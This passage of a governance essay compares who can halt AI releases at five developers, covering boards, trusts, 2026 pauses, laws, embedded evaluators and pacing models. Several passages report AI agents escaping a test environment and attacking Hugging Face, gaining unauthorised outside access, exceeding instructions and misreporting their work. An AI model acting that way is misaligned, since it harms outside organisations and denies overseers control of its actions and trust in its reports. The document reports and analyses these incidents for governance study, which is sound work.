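Accountability to one audience can also interfere with accountability to another. If a developer publishes every safety decision, outsiders can check it, but so can the investors and colleagues who would prefer a faster launch. The Southampton students who played for a group competed about half as often when their own side could not see what they did. An executive might likewise find it easier to accept a delay if she reported it confidentially to a regulator. But confidentiality would also hide the decision from employees who might notice that she had accepted too short a delay, or none. Showing the decision to a few employees with safety expertise, but not to the people who set her pay, might preserve some of the benefits of both openness and confidentiality.

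## Who can stop a release at an AI developer

In most companies the chief executive decides when to release a product, and directors who object strongly enough can replace her. Several AI developers have changed this arrangement. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, a nonprofit foundation chooses the directors. The founders of Meta and of the companies that own Google DeepMind and xAI have so many votes that other shareholders can rarely outvote them. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has both a public-interest trust and founder control. The table compares the five developers as of the end of November 2026.

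| | Who can halt training or a release | Who appoints and removes them | To whom they answer | Has anyone used the power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | Its leaders, or for releases the foundation's safety committee | The foundation's board, through its power over the company's directors | The foundation, with two state attorneys general watching | Yes, in 2026, but the committee's part is not public |
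| **Anthropic** | Its leaders, or the board | A trust elects most directors, and the founders' votes decide the rest | Shareholders, people the company affects, and a public mission | Yes, in 2026, but there is no known use by the trust |
| **Google DeepMind** | Its leaders and those of its parent, Alphabet, with advice from safety councils | Alphabet's board | Alphabet's shareholders, with about half the votes held by two founders | No clear public case |
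| **Meta** | Mark Zuckerberg and the managers under him | Shareholders, but Zuckerberg has most of the votes | In practice, mainly Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg said Meta delayed a model in 2026 |
| **xAI** | Elon Musk and the managers under him | The board of its owner, SpaceX, where Musk has control | In practice, mainly Musk | No clear public case |

### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

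OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later created a for-profit subsidiary. In October 2025 it turned that subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose against shareholders' profits. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, owns only a minority of the shares but can appoint and dismiss the company's directors. In Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), the Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett calls this arrangement unusual.

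OpenAI originally proposed, in December 2024, to separate its nonprofit from the company. According to Not For Private Gain, a group of critics, this would have left the nonprofit to do charitable work with no explicit connection to AI safety. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have opposed the restructuring, and they secured 20 concessions before letting it go ahead. The California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025) contains the concession that Not For Private Gain (2026) considers most important. It requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they make decisions about safety and security.

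A director who expects a three-month delay to cost 2 billion dollars must therefore ignore that cost when deciding how to vote. Under the rule, she could still vote against the delay because she thought a less careful rival would take the lead, since that is an argument about the mission.

The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can now stop the release of a new product, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model*, the committee formed in May 2024 included OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, so he was helping to review his own company's decisions. Four months later, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become an independent board committee led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist.

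The committee is only partly separate from the company. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a condition that gave OpenAI a year to ensure that at least two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, were not on the company's board. The other directors may sit on both boards and so supervise themselves. In The Philadelphia Inquirer, the critic Weissman calls the foundation's control "illusory", arguing that there is no evidence it has ever imposed its values on the company.

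OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes an internal Safety Advisory Group that recommends safeguards, leaders who accept or reject its recommendations, and a committee that oversees those decisions. The committee usually comes last, and if it does nothing, the release apparently goes ahead. This gives the committee less power than requiring its approval would, because members who hear about a problem late or can't agree on it won't stop the release.

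In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level. But OpenAI itself judges whether the risk is acceptable, using test results and what it calls a holistic judgement. The severe harms it considers include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage.

The committee therefore depends on what staff find and report. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. But OpenAI says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

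### Anthropic's trust and its seven founders

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but its directors may weigh profit against safety. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have five trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. The trustees earn nothing from the trust's single share and can't sell it, so they lose no money on it if the company's value falls. This makes them less like the leaders in earlier experiments who had to answer to their own group and competed harder.

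The trust can't dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. It can only elect and remove directors, who could then dismiss him. News reports generally say that the trust controls four of the seven board seats, but Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* says that it elects only three directors by itself and that other shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

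Suppose Amodei insisted on a release that the trustees thought was dangerous. They could replace their own three directors with people willing to dismiss him, but they would still be one vote short. If the three directors the founders chose supported Amodei, the seventh director would decide. The founders would also need that director's vote if their three directors wanted to proceed with a release and the trust's three wanted to stop it. The trust does have a majority of four out of seven, but it is less secure than it appears because it depends on the seventh director.

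The founders' power comes from another special share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on general shareholder matters. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use it, and the majority decides, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Four founders can therefore outvote all other shareholders combined on these matters. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts this with SpaceX, where power is concentrated in Musk.

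Anthropic's founders must settle on a single vote, and they are an unusually close group. All seven left OpenAI in 2020, and Dario Amodei's sister Daniela is the company's president. Group polarisation could therefore push them towards more caution or more speed, but nobody has published how they have voted on anything.

Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, its members in late 2026 are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Once most of the founders have gone and their special share no longer exists, the directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third of them up for election each year. That would slow down a hostile investor trying to take over the board, as well as shareholders trying to remove careless directors.

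### Founders who can't easily lose a vote

Google DeepMind has no trust or foundation above it. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework*, internal councils review the company's plans when a model approaches a dangerous level of capability. Their members are employees, so they answer to the executives whose projects they review. Those executives answer to Alphabet's board, which the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin can strongly influence through shares with extra votes.

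At Meta, Zuckerberg is chief executive and chairman and holds a majority of the shareholder votes, so the directors who supervise him need his votes to keep their seats. Musk is in a similar position at SpaceX, which owns xAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Both companies should be classed as developers where one person decides, even though they have boards.

Founder control protects a leader from investors, whether they want more speed or more safety. The Straits Times reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to 18 billion dollars over children's safety, after years of resisting activist shareholders who wanted the company to be more cautious on the issue. Whether founder control raises or lowers safety investment therefore depends partly on the founder, which fits the earlier finding that companies run by founders have more varied results.

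### The removal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, before OpenAI's restructuring, four of the six directors on its nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. They had the legal right to do so without any investor's approval.

Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI and also sold competing products, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. Anthropic also stood to gain from the turmoil, as Kantrowitz (2023) argued in *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity (And Its Own Untraditional Board)*.

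The evidence is mixed on whether the dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive was a fight between safety and profit, as many people remember it. Some of the directors cared a great deal about catastrophic risk. But a law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI's new board concluded that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The dismissal tested the board's power to remove a chief executive, but perhaps not its power to stop a dangerous release.

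OpenAI's directors could appoint a new chief executive, but they could not make employees stay. The employees had several reasons to side with Altman, including loyalty, distrust of a board that had explained little, and a planned share sale that would have made many of them rich. Their threat to leave was believable because a rival was ready to hire all of them. Anthropic's trust could face the same problem if its directors dismissed Amodei, since his staff also own shares and could work elsewhere.

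### Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, once committed the company to pausing development of more capable models if it didn't have adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

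Anthropic's reason was that stopping alone might make the world less safe. If a careful developer stopped and others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the one that stopped would be less able to do useful safety research. A developer in a stag hunt reasons this way when it doesn't trust its rivals to hold back.

Anthropic made the change because of what it expected competitors to do, not because of an accident or failed test, so this is the clearest evidence about rivalry among the four cases. However, this is Anthropic's own account, and a company that wanted to keep selling products would have had reason to give the same explanation. OpenAI had already reserved the right in 2025 to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones.

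The change also bears on the prediction by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that rivals should slow down if one firm convincingly commits to moving slowly. A policy that a company can rewrite isn't a very convincing commitment. Competitors might reasonably have expected Anthropic to abandon its promise once it became hard to keep, in which case the promise wouldn't have slowed them down.

Amodei later made what sounds like a stronger promise. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, he said that it would pace training and deployment for as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not "bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He made no exception for a competitor that was catching up. But Anthropic had already abandoned a written policy, and a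 public statement like this one is easier to abandon.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some work that summer after incidents involving their own models. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during testing.

OpenAI said in August that it had imposed a two-week pause on part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause six months earlier, so a developer without such a promise may still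 stop when something goes wrong.

In September, OpenAI stopped again, this time pausing the training of its most advanced models after finding more cases in which its AI agents had exceeded their instructions. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). Days later, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of a large reinforcement-learning run before continuing it.

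In their public statements about these pauses, the companies and their managers did not credit a vote by OpenAI's safety committee or a demand from Anthropic's trust. Those bodies may have pressed for the pauses in private, or managers may have acted early because they expected them to intervene.

Rivals kept launching models despite some support for slowing down. Amodei said in September that the industry needed to slow its pace, and Altman endorsed the idea. Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although he said Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, according to Reuters, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon eight days later, initially with restricted access. These launches are weak evidence about how rivals responded to OpenAI, because both companies had presumably planned them for months.

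Pausing training also loses a developer less revenue at first than pausing sales. OpenAI's customers could still pay for its existing models, so the main drawback of its pause was a later start on the next ones. OpenAI has said that the pause hurt its ability to compete, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), but there is no independent estimate of how much.

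The incidents show that people can't stop something they don't know about, and no voting rule can fix that. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* later alleged that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the July attack. OpenAI said it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later, so even a safety committee with complete power to halt training would have acted just as late.

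### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a new version of its most capable model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain also says that a model that persists when a task gets difficult is more useful but more likely to do something nobody authorised.

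Beaumont reports that researchers had raised the concerns. Jain announced the decision for OpenAI, but it is unclear from either account whether Jain, Altman or the foundation's committee made it. If Jain's team could have held back the model by itself, OpenAI's safety staff have more influence than their critics think. If Altman had to agree, they might have failed to persuade him in a week when he had more to gain from a launch.

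This may be the best example of a developer giving up a release for safety, but OpenAI had other reasons too. A model that exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, because a business can't safely give it access to its files. OpenAI also made the announcement a day before technology executives met President Donald Trump, while the company was under heavy criticism for earlier incidents. Holding back one model was a smaller sacrifice than it might have been, because OpenAI had added two others the week before and said more would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*.

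These cases are not a sound basis for ranking the five structures. OpenAI and Anthropic have different structures, yet both paused within weeks of each other, after similar incidents and under the same public pressure. Google, Meta and xAI did not disclose comparable incidents that summer, so nobody knows whether a controlling founder would have paused sooner or later than a company with a foundation or a trust. The public also doesn't hear about every decision, because a developer has to say something when its system has attacked another company but may never announce that it spent another month on testing.

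### Duties that bind the company

The day after OpenAI's announcement, executives of Nvidia and the five developers in the table signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with Google signing for Google DeepMind. The accord calls for internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor. Trump called it morally binding, but it has no legal force, so a company that breaks it risks only embarrassment and the government's anger.

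Other duties carry penalties. The amounts in the table are maximum fines under the three laws.

| | Whom it binds | What happens if they break it |
|---|---|---|
| **White House Accord** | The companies that signed, by promise only | No legal penalty |
| **California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act** | The developer | Up to 1 million dollars per violation |
| **New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027** | The developer | Up to 1 million dollars, then 3 million for later violations |
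| **European Union's AI Act** | The company that provides the model | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher |
| **OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general** | The foundation and the company | The attorneys general can go to court |

California's law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents, and it forbids them to punish employees who report dangers. New York's law is broadly similar. These rules make carelessness easier to discover, but the fines are small for companies of this size. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 16.96 billion dollars, or about 184 million a day, so a fine of 1 million dollars is about eight minutes' revenue. The European maximum of 3 per cent of annual revenue is about eleven days' revenue. That could outweigh the gain from releasing a model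 slightly early, if the developer expected to be caught.

None of these laws fines a named executive for an unsafe release. OpenAI's governance framework makes an American company responsible for complying with California's law and an Irish company responsible in the European Union. The Irish company's directors oversee the risks there. In British banking, by contrast, regulators can fine the responsible manager. An AI developer would pay the fine itself, and an executive would be personally affected only if the board or the shareholders then punished her.

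On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI's foundation and the company, leaving room to add up to 100 defendants it had not yet identified. It did not name Altman or any other executive. The foundation is supposed to restrain the company, so the lawsuit puts pressure on the overseer as well as the business.

California blames the July attack on "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety", and says OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has tested these claims. An OpenAI spokesperson replies in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) that the company has investigated openly and that the state has singled it out for a problem every major developer has found.

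Besides a fine, the state has asked for an order that would make OpenAI test and develop its models safely, according to Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. If the state wins, a judge could restrict OpenAI's training even if the company's leaders or the foundation's committee disagreed. But an order against one developer would leave its rivals free to continue, the situation Anthropic described when it dropped its promise to pause alone.

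### Outsiders who can look but not stop

In November OpenAI announced that four research organisations would place assessors inside the company, partly to meet its commitments under the accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI says the assessors will evaluate its models and safeguards, but it has not announced that they can delay a release.

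The assessors may also see less than Altman led people to expect. In September he promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

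The restriction matters because an employee who doubts a test may know which question an assessor should ask, and having to involve the company could discourage that employee from speaking to the assessor. If OpenAI helps decide whom the assessors meet, it can partly predict what they will find, which weakens the benefit of having to answer to outsiders.

### What a stock listing changes

Two of the five developers came under new pressure from shareholders in 2026. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June. Anthropic did the same on 19 November, raising a record 81.3 billion dollars at 83 dollars a share, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Alphabet and Meta had already been public for years.

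Anthropic's new shareholders can't outvote the founders or the trust, and the company warned them in its prospectus that its mission could conflict with its financial interests and lower the value of their shares. An investor who dislikes a delayed release can therefore do little except sell their shares.

Selling shares to the public can still affect people inside the company. Anthropic employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their shares on the first day, but most existing shareholders have to wait up to 180 days to sell the rest. During that time, the value of employees' savings can change whenever Anthropic announces a launch or a delay. In 2023, OpenAI's employees, many of whom had shares to sell, forced the board to take Altman back. Anthropic's founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their wealth, which should make them less sensitive to the share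 price, although the remainder would be worth billions.

Anthropic's spending plans may restrict it more than its shareholders do. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, which equals 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Only $69.8 billion is due within a year, and Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments even before it sold the shares, so it could afford a pause of several months. A much longer pause would be harder, because the plan makes sense only if revenue keeps growing quickly.

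The listing also showed that two rivals, Google and Amazon, each own more than 100 billion dollars' worth of Anthropic at the offer price. Google therefore profits if Anthropic beats it to a valuable discovery. In the precipice model, this would lower Google's enmity and with it the incentive to cut safety. But Anthropic has no similar stake in Google, so the effect would be stronger for Google than for Anthropic.

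Once a company is listed, American securities law lets investors sue its directors, and the executives who signed its prospectus, personally over false statements in the prospectus. If Anthropic had misled investors about its safety controls, its directors or executives could have to pay damages. Delaware law also lets shareholders with at least $2 million of stock in a listed public benefit corporation sue its directors for failing to balance profit against the public interest. People who own no shares can't bring that claim, even if the company's system has harmed them.

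## When rival developers decide together

A developer that slows down alone may let a less careful rival take the lead, the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its promise to pause. Rivals that slow down together avoid this problem, but each can then gain by cheating. They may also break the law, because an agreement to slow down resembles a cartel.

### A race against a moving safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* examines when two firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. Each firm can change its speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and its capability is its total progress so far. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or of society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms' capabilities are at or below the threshold. Once either firm passes it,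 both face a hazard, which is the yearly rate at which a disaster could end both firms' profits. The hazard may grow as the leading firm gets further above the threshold.

A firm's profits rise with its own capability at a rate α and fall with its rival's at a smaller rate β, so both earn more when they advance together. A firm that follows the racing strategy always advances at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, two firms that are both at the threshold move with it at speed g. If one firm is ahead, the other races to catch up, and the leader decides whether to wait.

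In the simplest case, the hazard is a constant λ everywhere above the threshold, and both firms start at the threshold. If both pace, their profits grow at g(α − β) a year with no risk of disaster. With a discount rate of r, each firm's future profits are worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) times its current annual profit. If both race, profits grow faster, at α − β a year, but only while the firms survive, so the multiple is 1/(r − (α − β) + λ). Pacing is at least as good as racing if λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β), that is, if the hazard is at least as large as the growth both firms give up by pacing.

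Suppose g = 0.5, α = 0.5 and β = 0.3. The cutoff is then 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or about a 9.5 per cent chance of disaster per year. The table uses a discount rate of 0.3 and gives the value of each firm's profits as a multiple of its current annual profit.

| Hazard | Both pace | Both race | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.05 (low)** | 5 | 6.7 | Racing |
| **0.15 (middle)** | 5 | 4 | Pacing and racing |
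| **0.30 (high)** | 5 | 2.5 | Pacing |

The cutoff of 0.1 comes from comparing two joint outcomes, both firms pacing and both racing. Since no firm can choose a joint outcome alone, the comparison doesn't show that pacing is an equilibrium. At a hazard of 0.15, a firm that raced while its rival kept pacing would earn 10, twice what it gets when both pace. Pacing therefore lasts only if the rival would respond. If each firm sees the other's moves at once and races in reply, a firm that cheats gets only the 4 from mutual racing. With immediate responses, a pacing equilibrium therefore also begins to exist at a hazard of 0.1.

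Racing remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, here 0.25. A firm that slows down alone gives up more growth than one that slows down with its rival, because it loses α on its own progress without the benefit of a slower competitor. Between 0.1 and 0.25, the firms are in a stag hunt, and a greater hazard helps them coordinate on slowing down. Above 0.25, a firm at the threshold would rather stay there than race, even if its rival never punished it for racing.

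If the firms are already above the threshold, existing systems remain dangerous during a pause, so the firms lose growth and still risk a disaster while they wait for safety research to catch up. In the example with a hazard of 0.15, they would wait for about a year at most, and would race on if safety research needed longer. A late start could therefore rule out an agreement that would have worked earlier.

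Fudenberg and Koh find that faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example lowers the two cutoffs to 0.04 and 0.1, so a hazard of 0.15 would move from the middle region to the high one. But the model fixes the speed of safety research, so firms can choose only how fast to develop capability. It therefore covers delay as a form of safety investment, but not staff or computing power.

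Rivals that cooperate may also settle on something riskier than pacing. Fudenberg and Koh show that, for some values in the middle region, including those in the example, both firms can earn more by taking turns to develop at some risk than by pacing. The firms count only their own profits, so the agreement they prefer may not be the one that protects everyone else.

### When progress is hidden

AI developers usually have more capable systems internally than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh include this in their model by letting each firm see its rival's progress only after a fixed delay, when the rival deploys its new system. A firm that races secretly can then build a lead before its rival reacts, and it keeps that lead even if both race afterwards. With g = 0.5, a year of undetected racing gives it a lead equal to half a year of full-speed development.

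An agreement can survive more secrecy when the hazard is larger. By the paper's formula, pacing in the example can last with a delay of up to 1.8 years when the hazard is 0.15, but only four months when it is 0.11. Above 0.25, it can last whatever the delay. But with any delay, mutual racing is also an equilibrium, however large the hazard, so openness can make an agreement possible but doesn't guarantee one.

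In this version of the model, a system creates no risk until its developer deploys it. But the July attack on Hugging Face came from models that OpenAI was still testing, so progress can be dangerous before anyone outside the developer knows about it. A developer that withholds its best models from customers but keeps improving them may reduce one risk while making it harder for rivals to trust it.

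### The most optimistic developer decides

Developers who trust one another completely could still release something harmful, because they disagree about what is harmful. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider several people who all want what is best for everyone, any of whom can act alone. If each relies on her own judgement, someone acts more often than is best. Bostrom and his colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

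Suppose that several developers, none of them greedy or afraid of losing a race, have a model whose publication would do 10 billion dollars more harm than good. Each developer estimates the net benefit of publishing, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 billion dollars. Each therefore has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that publication would do more good than harm. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is 58 per cent with five developers and 82 per cent with ten. If the five agreed to publish only when at least three of them were in favour, the chance of publication would fall to 3 per cent.

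A joint decision helps by combining judgments that err in different ways. If all five developers relied on the same mistaken forecast, voting would not correct it. Chief executives who read the same evaluations and share the same hopes may be closer to this case than to that of five independent judges.

*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from the winner's curse in auctions. A bidder who knows that winners tend to overpay can bid less, and a developer could similarly demand a safety margin before acting alone. If each of the five published only when it estimated a net benefit of at least 12 billion dollars, the chance of the harmful publication would drop from 58 to 7 per cent. The chance of publishing a model with a true net benefit of 10 billion dollars would still be 93 per cent. But this remedy suits altruists better than competitors, because a developer that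 adopts such a margin loses sales to those that don't.

The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who acted without society's consent have mostly done good, and points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't support a general rule of conformity. Requiring all five developers to approve would also block a model with a net benefit of 10 billion dollars in 58 per cent of cases. That may be too often for an ordinary product. The case for a joint decision is stronger where the harm would be irreversible, since a developer can publish a useful model later but can't take back a published one.

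### Proposals to slow down together

Staff at AI companies called for coordination before their chief executives did. In July 2026 an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" urged the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing frontier AI. By mid-September, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed it, according to Fudenberg and Koh. The letter makes it harder for an executive to assume that her staff want her to race, although it doesn't show what employees who didn't sign think.

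On 12 September Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. Developers had begun to use AI to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and the Hugging Face attack had shown him what a more capable group of agents might do. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, because current models are advanced enough for researchers to learn from. He argued that researchers would not have known what to do with the extra time in 2023.

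Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic promised to do even if others did not. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes what the second step could involve. Developers might limit the computing power used in a training run, or agree that a model able to break into computers at a certain rate must pass specified tests before they develop it further.

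In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, the evaluators matter most because they could shorten the delay before rivals learn about a developer's progress, but only if they share some of what they see. An evaluator who checks a company's safety practices but keeps its capabilities confidential does little to reassure a rival that the company isn't racing.

Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and said that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but later added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities in this way is close to the case where secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race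 They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

At the end of November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing more generally. He still considered a full pause infeasible and undesirable. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, describes one of the speed limits as a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to build the next. If a developer would otherwise produce a new model every four months and had to stop work during the wait, the rule would slow it by at least a third. In practice, it could keep working with its older models, so the slowdown would be smaller.

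On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to prove their safeguards before each new threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke out that day too, supporting a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. These proposals overlap, but an agreement would require the companies to choose one threshold and one way of measuring it.

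The practical results so far are modest. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and Ya Libnan reports that the company postponed some releases and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes the White House Accord, in which six companies agreed to meet regularly and establish safety standards. Eleven weeks after the first essay, there was no new law, and the companies had not announced a common limit on speed.

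### Rules that also protect the leaders

Critics suspect that the largest developers want rules because smaller ones can't afford them. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) calls this raising rivals' costs and argues that a burden Anthropic has already accepted becomes an advantage once the state imposes it on everyone. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, makes a similar argument about fixed costs. If audits cost every developer 50 million dollars a year, they would take less than 0.1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue at its recent rate, but half the revenue of a company that earns 100 million.

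The objection applies more strongly to some parts of the plan than to others. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) separates the first step, which binds the company making the promise, from the other two, which also bind its competitors. Admitting evaluators is expensive and risks exposing secrets, so it is some evidence of sincerity. Asking for limits on other companies is weaker evidence, because a selfish market leader would ask for them too.

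Legislators could reduce the problem by applying the rules only to the most capable systems, as Amodei proposes. A start-up that builds a modest model would then pay nothing, although it would face the full cost if it caught up. But such rules could miss smaller models that anyone can download and alter, which also worry safety advocates. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* instead suggests requiring developers that receive legal protection for cooperating to publish capable models on a regular schedule, after independent risk tests. That would help outsiders compete, but if one developer underestimated a model's risks, its release couldn't be undone.

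The evaluators' independence is another concern. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* points out that METR, one of the main evaluators, gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. It also reports that Anthropic will pay another evaluator, Accenture, 1 billion dollars over five years. Neither fact shows that an evaluator has hidden anything, but one that depends on a company for such a large contract may be reluctant to upset it. Rivals won't slow down unless they believe the evaluators' reports. A regulator could assign evaluators and collect the fees, so that no developer chose its own.

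A self-interested proposal can still reduce danger, and in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues it can also be sincere. A harder test of sincerity is whether executives support rules that would make them lose their lead.

### What competitors may legally agree

An agreement between rival developers to slow down could break American competition law, whatever its motive. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight explain that courts automatically condemn some kinds, including price fixing and bare agreements to limit output, and judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A court that regarded slower development as reduced output could reject an agreement without considering its effect on safety.

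The developers' legal position depends on the wording and content of their agreement. Those that invest together in safety research while each sets its own timetable are in a much better position than those that promise one another to slow down. An existing law on joint research gives only partial protection. Companies have therefore asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

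Officials from both parties doubt that developers need an antitrust exemption to cooperate on safety. In Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, says that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, says the law doesn't prohibit genuine cooperation on safety. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, has offered to meet any developer with a concern. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the request for an exemption a ruse.

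The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of cooperation. Woodward pointed to a 2014 policy statement that allows companies to share technical information about cyberattacks. Similar terms would probably let developers share a newly discovered way to make models misbehave. But Mondaq notes that the statement doesn't settle whether they may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. That may be true of research and testing but not of an agreement to limit the pace of development.

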